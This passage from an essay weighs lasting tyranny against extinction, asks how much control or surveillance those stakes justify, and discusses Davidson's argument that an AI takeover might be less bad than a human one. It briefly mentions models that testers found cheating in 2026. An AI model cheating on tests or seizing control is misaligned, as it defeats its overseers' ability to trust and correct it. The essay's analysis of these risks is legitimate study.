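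Someone could reasonably put the value of a lasting tyranny well above that. About half of the world's countries are autocracies by the count that 80,000 Hours cites, and most people in them presumably think their lives are worth living. But a lasting tyranny might resemble the rule of the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people in four years. If most lives under it were miserable, its value could be below zero, making it worse than extinction.

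Some philosophers also think that failing to create happy people harms nobody, but that creating miserable people is wrong. On this view, centuries of misery could easily be worse than a quick extinction. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might conclude the opposite, because extinction would kill all of them, while most would survive tyranny.

People also disagree about how much freedom matters. Sienicki and Sienicki note that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the future and still be prosperous. Someone who values comfort and happiness might think such a world nearly as good as a free one, while someone who thinks people must govern themselves would consider it a terrible loss, even if nobody in it complained.

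The universe might still contain things of value after an AI takeover. In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson leans toward thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a human one. He reasons that developers train AI to be kind and honest, while evolution often rewarded selfishness, and that a person who seizes the world is more likely than most to be cruel or vengeful. He admits that an AI takeover would suggest that alignment had failed, and that future AIs trained mostly to finish tasks might create almost nothing people would value. A commenter on the LessWrong version recalled that several people there had considered the question and concluded that a human takeover was probably better.

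Davidson's argument relies partly on how nice current models seem, so the cheating that testers found in 2026 weakens it. It also won't persuade anyone who cares about the survival of humans in particular, since a future full of contented AIs wouldn't make up for human extinction.

People who can't decide between these views could average them. Someone who thinks r is equally likely to be 0.3 or 1.5 would use 0.9 and reject control in the original example. But an average lets extreme views dominate. If there were even a 1% chance that tyranny was 1,000 times as bad as extinction, r would be at least 10, and control would almost never be worthwhile. An equally extreme view of extinction would justify almost any amount of surveillance. *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world* criticizes Bostrom, and a reader objected that Bostrom would agree that surveillance and totalitarianism also carry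 astronomical risks. The author accepted this and replied that the panopticon seemed mostly a vivid picture of what such enormous stakes might justify.
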